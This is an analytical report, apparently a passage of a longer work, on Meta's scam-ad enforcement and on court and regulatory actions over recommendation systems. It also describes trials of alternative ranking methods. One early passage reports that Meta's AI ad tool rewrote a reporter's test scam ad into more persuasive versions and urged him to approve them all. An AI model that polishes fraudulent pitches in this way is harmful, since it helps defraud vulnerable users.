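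Fraudsters can also afford high bids. If one in 500 people who click loses $5,000, each click is worth $10 on average to the fraudster. An honest shop that makes a $40 profit from one click in 50 can pay only 80 cents per click.

Meta's software can even improve an advertiser's sales pitch. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought ads asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He describes the test in part of an award-winning series republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta's AI tool offered ten new versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and suggested he approve them all so that the system could spend the budget on whichever performed best. Horwitz ran the original ads instead. They reached more than 20,000 users, and one person who replied had been up all night looking for work.

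### When to ban a suspected fraudster

Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, according to Reuters. Whether that is too cautious depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and V the loss from banning an honest advertiser. Leaving the advertiser alone has an expected cost of p × H, and a ban has an expected cost of (1 − p) × V. A ban is therefore better when

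p × H > (1 − p) × V

which is the same as

p > V ÷ (V + H)

| Loss from banning an honest advertiser | Ban when p is above |
|---|---|
| A quarter of H | 0.20 |
| Equal to H | 0.50 |
| 4 times H | 0.80 |
| 19 times H | 0.95 |

A cut-off of 0.95 is right only if V is 19 times H. If a fraudster would take $20,000 from users before Meta stopped them some other way, a mistaken ban would have to cost $380,000 to justify that cut-off. A ban could cost that much for a company that makes most of its sales through Facebook and can't get the decision reversed, but this is unlikely for a small advertiser with access to a working appeal process.

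If the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often fraud actually occurs, then p already accounts for the fact that honest advertisers far outnumber fraudsters. Their greater number is then no extra reason for Meta to be careful. Of 100 advertisers with a calibrated score of 0.94, about 94 are fraudulent, and Meta's rule would let all 100 stay in business to protect the six or so that are honest.

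If the scores overstate the likelihood of fraud and only 60 of the 100 are fraudulent, the rule is easier to defend. Meta could test this by having investigators examine a random sample of advertisers just below the cut-off. It has not published the results of any such check.

The formula also assumes that Meta must either ban an advertiser or do nothing. Suppose a milder measure prevents half the harm from a fraudster and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. A ban then prevents only the other half of the fraudster's harm, so 0.95 is the right cut-off if V is about 10.6 times H. This makes Meta's rule more reasonable, though V still has to be large.

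A company that considered only its own finances would count fines and departing users instead of the victims' losses, and it would subtract the money that the fraudster pays for ads. If the fraudster paid more than the fraud cost the company, the company would not ban the fraudster even if it were certain of the fraud. A Meta document from November 2024 makes a similar comparison. Scam ads with "higher legal risk" earned $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". In another document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Reuters reports that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, but Stone denied that this was company policy.

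Meta also tolerated repeated violations. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Suppose 1% of advertisers are fraudulent, and each flag is five times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest advertiser. If the flags are independent, five of them raise the probability of fraud to 97%, so eight is more than the 95% rule requires. But if the software repeatedly misjudges the same honest ad, the extra flags add little information. Large honest advertisers will also collect more flags by chance. One with 50,000 ads would have 500 flags if the software wrongly flagged 1% of them. Meta could correct for size by measuring the share of an advertiser's ads that break its rules instead of counting strikes.

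Better scores would not catch every scam, because Meta's rules don't cover some of them. Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams, and staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The others, including ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### Who still wins after a penalty bid

In 2024 Meta began making suspected fraudsters below the 95% cut-off pay more to win an ad auction. It calls this a "penalty bid". One such advertiser was Beijing Tengze, among Meta's 200 largest in the world. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deception, but charged it more instead of banning it. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

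The size of the penalty is not public, so this example uses invented numbers. In each auction, two honest advertisers bid $4 and $3 per click against one advertiser suspected of fraud. Users are equally likely to click on any of the ads, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The penalty halves the suspect's bid when Meta ranks the ads.

| Suspect's bid | No action | Penalty bid | Ban |
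|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Suspect wins, pays $4 | Honest advertiser wins, pays $3 | Honest advertiser wins, pays $3 |
| $7 | Suspect wins, pays $4 | Honest advertiser wins, pays $3.50 | Honest advertiser wins, pays $3 |
| $12 | Suspect wins, pays $4 | Suspect wins, pays $8 | Honest advertiser wins, pays $3 |
| Meta receives | $12 | $14.50 | $9 |

The penalty prices out two of the three suspects. The third pays twice as much as before, and Meta keeps the extra $4, which ultimately comes from the victims. The suspect who can afford $12 is presumably the one who takes the most from users per click, so the penalty may leave the most lucrative frauds running. It also prices out any honest advertiser bidding $5 or $7 whom Meta suspects.

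Whether the penalty raises Meta's revenue depends on the mix of high and low bidders among the suspects. If five suspects bid $5 for every one who bids $12, Meta would receive $24 by doing nothing, $23 with the penalty and $18 with a ban.

The penalty can therefore be seen as both a deterrent and a source of income. Stone said it was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, Meta did not profit from the penalty compared with doing nothing. Uren thinks the penalty is just as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads, because "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit". This criticism is stronger when the penalty is compared with a ban, but Meta has not published that comparison.

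A penalty equal to the expected harm would be much harsher than the one in the example. A fraudster won't bid more for a click than it expects to take from the person who clicks, so the average harm per click is at least the bid. If a suspect has a 90% chance of being a fraudster, the penalty should remove at least 90% of the bid. The $12 bid would then count as $1.20 at most, and both honest advertisers would beat it.

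Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, has suggested forcing platforms to give up any money they earn from scam ads, possibly to groups that fight fraud. In the example, Meta would then gain nothing from the $8 and would earn more by selling the space to the honest advertiser for $3.

### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets questionable advertisers could not take actions that might cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. That limit was about $135 million for the first half of the year, and it included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

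In the same six months, Meta would have earned about $3.5 billion from higher-risk scam ads. If it lost all the revenue from every ad it blocked, the limit would have let the team remove less than 4% of these ads by value. But another advertiser usually buys the vacated space. If replacement ads recovered 80% of the lost revenue, the team could have removed about 19%.

Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The planned fall of 2.8 percentage points by the end of 2025 is almost 19 times the 0.15% limit. Meta could have met both the target and the limit only if other ads replaced most of the lost revenue, or if the limit was as flexible as Stone says.

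Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that enforcement worked when the company put resources into it. Meta earned more than $18 billion in 2024 from Chinese companies advertising to people abroad, and it calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and readmitted new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. According to one document, Meta had earlier ordered the team to pause its work, partly because of "follow-up from Zuck", meaning the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

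### What happens when one country blocks the ads

Taiwan required Meta to verify every advertiser's identity and threatened a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta complied.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports falls of 96% in investment scams and 94% in impersonation, but it had also introduced its own detection software and a public reporting site.

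Many of the blocked ads went to people in other countries instead. If an advertiser spreads $1,000 evenly over five countries and one of them blocks the ad, Meta's software can raise spending in each of the other four from $200 to $250. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted", and "this would go for harm as well". A national rule can therefore protect a country's residents while part of the harm moves abroad.

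Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. It decided to verify them only where the law required it, according to documents Horwitz describes in articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. Stone disputes that Meta has tried to stall regulation, and says verification is "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now bring in 70% of revenue.

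### Meta's evidence of improvement

Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. A month later, Stone put the fall at "well over 50%" in 15 months (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*).

A fall in reports is encouraging, but it may partly reflect users reporting fewer of the scam ads they see. If users saw 30% fewer scam ads and became 40% less likely to report each one, reports would fall by 58%. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta's staff found in 2023 that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but users who get no response to one kind of report may not bother with the other.

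Removal figures are also hard to interpret. Platformer notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024 and takes this as a sign that Meta does less than its rivals, but Google might have received more scam ads. A better measure, which no platform publishes, would be the share of all ad showings that are scams. Independent reviewers could estimate it from a random sample.

Meta's staff have changed what outsiders find when they search the company's public Ad Library. In Japan, staff repeated the searches that regulators were likely to make and deleted the scam ads that came up. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that the deletions also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, which is a benefit. But once staff have cleaned up the most likely searches, outsiders can't use them to judge how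 common scam ads are elsewhere on the platform.

### Lawsuits and official action

In June 2025, before the leak, 42 US attorneys general asked Meta to act against investment scams, according to NAAG's *42 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Meta to Take Action* (2025). After the first Reuters article, two senators called for federal investigations, and in December the US Virgin Islands sued Meta.

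Santa Clara County in California followed with a lawsuit in May 2026, on behalf of all the state's residents, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) argues that fraudsters in the auctions also harm honest advertisers by raising prices and taking their places. In the example above, a $7 bid from the suspect raises the honest winner's price from $3 to $3.50, and a $12 bid makes the honest advertiser lose.

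In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams. It wants refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits from the ads, and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). One ad the state cites offered to undo Alzheimer's within 45 days, and Meta's Ad Library contained over 2,000 versions of it. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations in these US cases are true. Both complaints rely heavily on the documents Reuters reported, so they are only partly independent evidence.

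In September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court in Germany held Meta liable for fraudulent ads because the company controls who sees them, according to Wannenmacher (2026), in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*. Fraudsters had used the logo and founder of Finanzfluss, a financial information service, to advertise dubious investments. Finanzfluss had reported nearly 260 violations, and the court ordered Meta to remove such ads and pay damages, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). The ruling is not final, and Meta is considering legal steps, according to ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026).

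On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission criticizes Meta for failing to assess the fraudsters' tactics properly, detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and give users adequate tools for reporting them. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks.

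Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can contest the findings before the Commission decides. The maximum fine, 6% of turnover, would be about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is far more than the $1 billion in penalties Meta had expected. It is also more than Meta's highest estimate for the first-year cost of universal verification, roughly $10 billion.

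## Court and regulator findings on recommendation systems

The Frankfurt court held Meta liable for fraudulent ads, relying on Meta's control over who sees them. A US court would first have to decide whether the claim blames Meta for other people's speech, because federal law usually protects platforms from such claims. The answer often depends on whether the court treats a recommendation as the platform's own act or as part of publishing what somebody else wrote.

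### Section 230 and the first cases about matching

The protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Under it, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the website. The statute doesn't mention recommendations.

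Herrick v. Grindr was an early test of how Section 230, the US law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, applies to matching. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent strangers to his home and workplace expecting sex. By Herrick's account, more than a thousand men responded, and Grindr took no effective action despite about 100 complaints. He argued that the app was defective because it couldn't keep out an impersonator. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Grindr, reasoning that the harm came from what the former boyfriend had written and that the matching and location features were neutral tools, equally available to honest users and abusers.

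Neutrality in this sense is a weak assurance of safety, because a neutral tool can also connect buyers and sellers of illegal images.

Omegle, a video chat service that paired strangers at random, paired an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her. In 2022 a federal court in Oregon let her claim against the company proceed because Omegle could have avoided pairing children with adults without reviewing anything its users said. The federal appeals court that covers Oregon weakened that reasoning in 2025, when it rejected a similar claim against Grindr by a man who had used the app at 15.

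### Anderson v. TikTok and M.P. v. Meta

Two other federal appeals courts have reached opposite conclusions about ranked feeds. TikTok's feed showed 10-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. In 2024 the Third Circuit ruled in Anderson v. TikTok that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of the video.

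The Third Circuit started from Moody v. NetChoice, in which the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection and ordering of posts as the platform's own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own expression, it can't also be information provided by someone else, which is all that Section 230 covers. The court added that the case might be different if Anderson had found the video through a search.

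M.P. v. Meta concerned the racist murder of nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of the murdered pastor alleged that Facebook's ranking had radicalized the killer by showing him extremist posts to keep him engaged. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled that Section 230 barred her injury claims. The court reasoned that a company arranging content with software is acting as a publisher, just as a newspaper editor is when putting an article on the front page. It also found that her claims would fail without Section 230, because her complaint showed no plausible link between the killer's use of Facebook and the murders.

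The Third and Fourth Circuits both regard ranking as a kind of editing, but they disagree about whether Section 230 protects it. The Third Circuit treats the result as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover, while the Fourth Circuit treats editing as the work of a publisher, which the law protects.

The Fourth Circuit's view has a practical advantage. Every website has to put posts in some order, so little of Section 230's protection would remain if sorting them forfeited it. But nobody who uploaded a Blackout Challenge video recommended it to a particular 10-year-old. This objection is stronger when a platform suggests that two people meet. In a 2019 partial dissent in Force v. Facebook, Judge Robert Katzmann argued that Facebook sends a message of its own when it suggests a friend or a group.

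Anderson may help plaintiffs less than it appears to, because if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the platform can claim First Amendment protection for it. Moody left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is expression at all. Most ranking formulas don't fit that description neatly, because the company chooses how to weight the predictions drawn from users' behaviour.

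Both rulings came at a stage when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. Neither decided what had happened, so Anderson doesn't establish that TikTok was responsible for the girl's death.

### Software that screens job applicants

A score that ranks job applicants is the software company's own product, so Section 230 is less of an obstacle. It is harder to decide whether the company or the employer is liable for discrimination. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

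Workday replied that it sells software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that US discrimination law could still cover Workday as the employers' agent. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday part of the traditional hiring task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward. A company that sells an ordinary spreadsheet would not be liable as an agent, because the employer would supply the rule for sorting applicants.

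In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. They allege disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. Neither ruling found that the software had a disparate impact, and Workday denies that it does.

A mistake in screening software can do much more harm to an applicant when many employers use the same software. Suppose ten employers each judge a qualified person independently, and each has a 30% chance of offering an interview. The chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If all ten instead rely on the same score and make the same decision, the chance is only 30%. Real employers set different criteria, so their decisions would not be identical, but the example shows why it matters whether a plaintiff can sue the software's supplier as well as each employer.

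### The 2026 cases over harm to children

States and families suing over harm to children tried to avoid Section 230 by challenging the design of the platforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher, and targeted the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products. These are the main outcomes:

| Case | Allegation | Outcome | Required change to recommendations |
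|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March | Meta misled young people about risks | $375 million penalty | None |
| Los Angeles jury, March | Addictive design harmed one young woman | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | None |
| New Mexico judge, August | Facebook and Instagram are a public nuisance | $567 million and five years of restrictions | No recommending minors to adults they aren't connected to |
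| Tennessee trial, August | Meta concealed harm to young people | Settled before a verdict | None beyond the states' settlement |
| States' federal trial, August | Meta built features that drive compulsive use and misled the public | Settlement of up to $18 billion | An optional feed without algorithmic ranking |

Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, describes the New Mexico verdict as a finding that Meta harms children's mental health. However, the jury based the penalty on how many young people lacked a proper warning, not on how many became ill. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 violations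 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each.

A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently harmed the plaintiff, K.G.M., and made Meta responsible for 70% of the damages, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. K.G.M. testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

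Jurors in a civil case generally need to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. The verdict in K.G.M.'s case settled what happened to one person, and the case combined several features, so the verdict can't establish how much harm the ranking did. The Uber verdicts have the same limitation.

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but few have produced a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial in late October, leaving Snap, Snapchat's owner, as the only defendant.

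### What the New Mexico order changes

In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. His order of 6 August 2026 contains the most direct court findings so far on a system that matches people.

He found that Instagram and Facebook recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to vulnerable children, if the software predicts engagement. An internal Meta document from June 2019 reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 chat, a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. These records support what researchers had seen with test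 accounts. The figures are less precise than they look, because the 80% comes from a chat message and the order gives no figure for how often Instagram recommended teenagers to other adults.

Biedscheid concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents create the most significant harm in sexual exploitation. He excluded WhatsApp from the order mainly because it doesn't recommend people or content.

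For five years, Meta must not recommend the account of any New Mexico user under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to that user. Adults can still search for a relative by name. The ban works only if Meta knows which users are minors. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but he decided that a federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children to check their ages.

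The state also wanted Meta to change the objective of its ranking algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure that value over the long run. Biedscheid agreed that engagement is not the only possible objective, but he refused to order any change to the algorithms' design apart from the ban on recommending minors.

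One reason he gave was that the state's requests were too vague to measure. Another was that ranking, autoplay and infinite scroll are common across the industry, so restricting them at Meta alone could damage the company and push users to its rivals. He also said that an order to change how Meta displays other people's posts would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

The last reason seems inconsistent with the rest of the ruling. Biedscheid had cited Anderson when he decided that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the state was challenging features, not posts. It is hard to see why ranking would count as a feature when the court decides liability but as publishing when it decides the remedy. One possible answer is that an order to pay for harm leaves Meta free to choose its ranking, whereas an order to rank differently does not. Meta has said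 it will appeal, according to Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), so a higher court may have to settle the point.

Most of the order therefore leaves the ranking of posts unchanged. It limits teenagers to 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) on Facebook and Instagram combined, turns off most notifications at night and during school, and hides "like" counts unless a parent agrees to show them. The software can still choose the most engaging posts to show teenagers within that limit. KANW (2026) reported that New Mexico's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what the state can do to protect children online.

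### The dispute about causation

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, provided the main statistical evidence in New Mexico. He estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have it without social media. This kind of figure is called an attributable fraction.

Suppose 100 of 500 children who use social media lightly have a mental health concern, compared with 153 of 500 who use it heavily. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 53 of the 253 cases, or 21%. But if half of the difference exists because unhappy children spend more time online, heavy use would account for about 10%.

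Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the state's survey and relied on published research with strong designs. Three of Meta's experts replied that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies with clinical experience and testimony from schools. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients, but that has little bearing on whether a study can separate cause from correlation.

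The two sides were partly answering different questions about causation. A scientist may want to rule out every other explanation before calling something a cause, but New Mexico law requires only that Meta's conduct be one significant link to the harm, even if there are others. Biedscheid acknowledged that poverty, violence and other companies' apps also contribute, and he reduced the payment to reflect Meta's market share.

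Even if Ward's estimate is right, it covers social media as a whole, including bullying in private messages and sleep lost to chatting with friends. It therefore can't show how many children would be better off if Meta changed only its ranking. The experiment on X found no detectable effect of a ranked feed on life satisfaction over seven weeks, but it did not focus on children.

### The argument that these verdicts endanger lawful speech

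Mike Masnick, a harsh critic of Meta, opposes the March verdicts against the company. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026), he argues that an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations would addict nobody if every video showed paint drying. He concludes that the design does harm only through the posts it delivers, so a lawsuit over design is a lawsuit over content.

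If he is right, Section 230 could become irrelevant without Congress repealing it. A lawyer could call it a design choice when a search engine ranks results or a forum sorts posts. A small forum can't afford a seven-week trial as Meta can, so it might remove lawful discussions of self-harm or eating disorders, including those that help people recover.

The paint example shows that the harm requires content, but it doesn't show that design adds nothing. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, two feeds can be equally enjoyable and still differ in how hard they are to stop using. Masnick's objection is most persuasive when a court would have to decide which posts a feed should favour. It is much weaker against a rule that stops a platform from recommending children to unconnected adults, because the platform can follow that rule without judging their posts.

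### The Tennessee trial and the states' settlement

Tennessee accused Meta of concealing harm to young people's mental health. A state jury heard opening statements on 27 July 2026, and the case settled on 26 August before the jury gave a verdict, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026).

The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm opened Meta's defence by testifying that the company's efforts to protect children also protect its profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. This is plausible for harms that drive people away, because Meta earns nothing from a teenager who quits after a stranger's threats, and advertisers don't want to appear beside abuse. It is less convincing for harms that keep people on the app. A 2020 Meta presentation cited in the New Mexico order linked fewer notifications to fewer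 sessions and less time on the app. Turning off notifications at night may help a teenager sleep, but by Meta's own reasoning it also reduces use.

The wider settlement came on the same day, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. The California Attorney General and others had alleged that Meta designed features to drive compulsive use while misleading the public about the risks. In the same trial, 29 states also claimed that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

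TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.1 billion over ten years. That averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 2% of its 2025 profit. Meta must pay up to $5 billion more if YouTube and TikTok each agree to pay roughly that much and adopt comparable rules.

By default, teenagers will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, excluding messages and long videos, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the daily limit, which drops to one hour if TikTok and YouTube join. Meta (2026) argues that such protections will be truly effective only if those two platforms adopt them too. Biedscheid had also worried that teenagers would move to another app.

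Meta must also offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic ranking, but the ranked feed remains the default unless a parent changes it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who testified at the federal trial, compares the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. He wants Meta to address the effects of the recommendations themselves.

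A settlement is weaker evidence of whether the allegations were true than a verdict is, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of losing. But a settlement can change more. The Los Angeles jury could award only money, whereas the federal judge made Meta's promises part of a binding judgment. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so they are due by late February 2027. The lawsuits by families and school districts continue, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

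### The European duty to assess and reduce risks

The EU's Digital Services Act gives large platforms duties about their own systems, and so largely avoids the question of whose speech a recommendation is. Platforms still have some protection from liability for what users post, but those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being. The act specifically requires platforms to consider their recommender systems both when assessing the risks and when reducing them.

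The European Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular recommendation injured a particular child. It can act if a company failed to examine a foreseeable risk, as it did against Temu, or did too little about the risk.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations encourage compulsive use, and that its screen-time tools did too little to prevent this. It suggested that TikTok add breaks and change its recommender system, which goes further than the New Mexico order. TikTok rejected the findings. That summer the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Facebook and Instagram, according to the French child-protection association e-Enfance's *Meta forced to strengthen protection for teenagers in the United States* (2026).

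In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case after an investigation. The company can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The Commission can also close a case by making the company's own commitments legally binding. These findings show that the Commission considers the evidence serious, but they don't establish a breach. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned misleading verification badges and access to data, not addictive ranking.

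The broad duty lets the Commission address a whole ranking system, but the act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a company may not learn that it has done too little until the Commission objects. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's requests partly because they were similarly open-ended.

The act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling the user, a rule specific enough for a court to enforce directly. Meta offered such a feed, but its apps switched people back to the profiled one. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users on the feed they had chosen. The order did not change the ranking for users who never chose another feed. Meta said it would appeal.

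## Trials of different ranking objectives

The New Mexico judge refused to order a new ranking objective for Meta partly because the state's requests were too vague to measure. Several companies and research groups have written precise alternative objectives and tried them on real users. Some trials ran inside a platform, while others used browser add-ons, which re-order a page on the user's own computer without the platform's cooperation.

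### Spreading attention

CoupLink, the Japanese dating service, shows each man the women with whom a "date" (a mutual like) is most probable. A woman who logs in often and returns most likes therefore appears in a great many men's lists. Sekiya and colleagues redesigned the ranking to reduce this congestion, and began by changing how they count success. They assume that a woman who gets several dates in a day pursues only one of them, chosen at random, which they call an "effective date". If she expects μ dates a day, each one counts as this fraction of an effective date:

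(1 − e^−μ) ÷ μ

Suppose Aya expects 3 dates a day and Emi expects 0.2. At those rates, a date with Aya counts as 0.32 and a date with Emi as 0.91. If the service shows Emi to some of the men who would have seen Aya, Aya might lose 0.5 expected dates and Emi gain only 0.3, because she suits these men less well. Total expected dates fall by 0.2, but effective dates rise by 0.18, because Aya loses 0.03 effective dates and Emi gains 0.21.

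The new method goes through all possible pairs in order, starting with the pair most likely to go on a date. It recommends the woman to the man if he has room in his list and her expected dates for that day are still below 1.5. If a pair would take her over the limit, the method shows her to that man only some of the time. For example, if she has 1.47 expected dates so far and the next pair would add 0.05, he sees her with probability 0.03 ÷ 0.05, or 60%. The limit affects only the most sought-after women.

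In simulations with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, the results per day were:

| | Existing ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Dates per man | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| Effective dates per man | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Women with at least one date | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Men with at least one date | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that nearly a fifth of the men who would have had a date on a given day no longer get one. The gain in effective dates also depends on the assumption that a busy woman's extra dates are worth nothing.

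CoupLink then used the new ranking for two weeks in January 2026 in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old one in two other regions for comparison. Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes a day. The number of dates and the share of women who got one did not change detectably. There was weak evidence that messaging fell slightly.

The results look better without the busiest 0.1% of women on each day, with effective dates rising and messaging staying the same. Sekiya and colleagues argue that these women were distorting the averages. Before the test, they received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto, but their dates led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did. This explanation is reasonable, but the redesign works by moving attention away from these women, so excluding them counts most of its gains and few of its losses. Also, only one region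 was treated, so a local event could have produced differences of this size.

Job sites have a similar problem with famous employers, who may receive more applications than they read. Su and colleagues designed a method that ranks employers for all job seekers together, to maximize the total number of matches. It accounts for how far down a pile of applications each employer is likely to read. Suppose an employer always reads the best application, reads the second half the time and the third a third of the time. An applicant in third place whom the employer would invite with probability 0.6 has only a 20% chance of an invitation. The same applicant may do better with a less well-known employer who would invite them with probability 0.4 but reads their application first. Su and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on data from a system they built to suggest whom to meet at a computer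 science conference, so its effect on hiring is still unknown.

### Fair representation in candidate searches

LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that ranks candidates by how likely they are to be hired. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company changed the tool so that the top results would have the same gender mix as everyone who met the recruiter's criteria.

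The software fills the list one place at a time. If a group makes up a share p of the qualified candidates, the first k places must include at least p × k of its members, rounded down. When a group is about to fall below this minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its maximum, which is p × k rounded up. If 60% of the qualified candidates are women and the rest are men, the first five places go to the three highest-scoring women and the two highest-scoring men.

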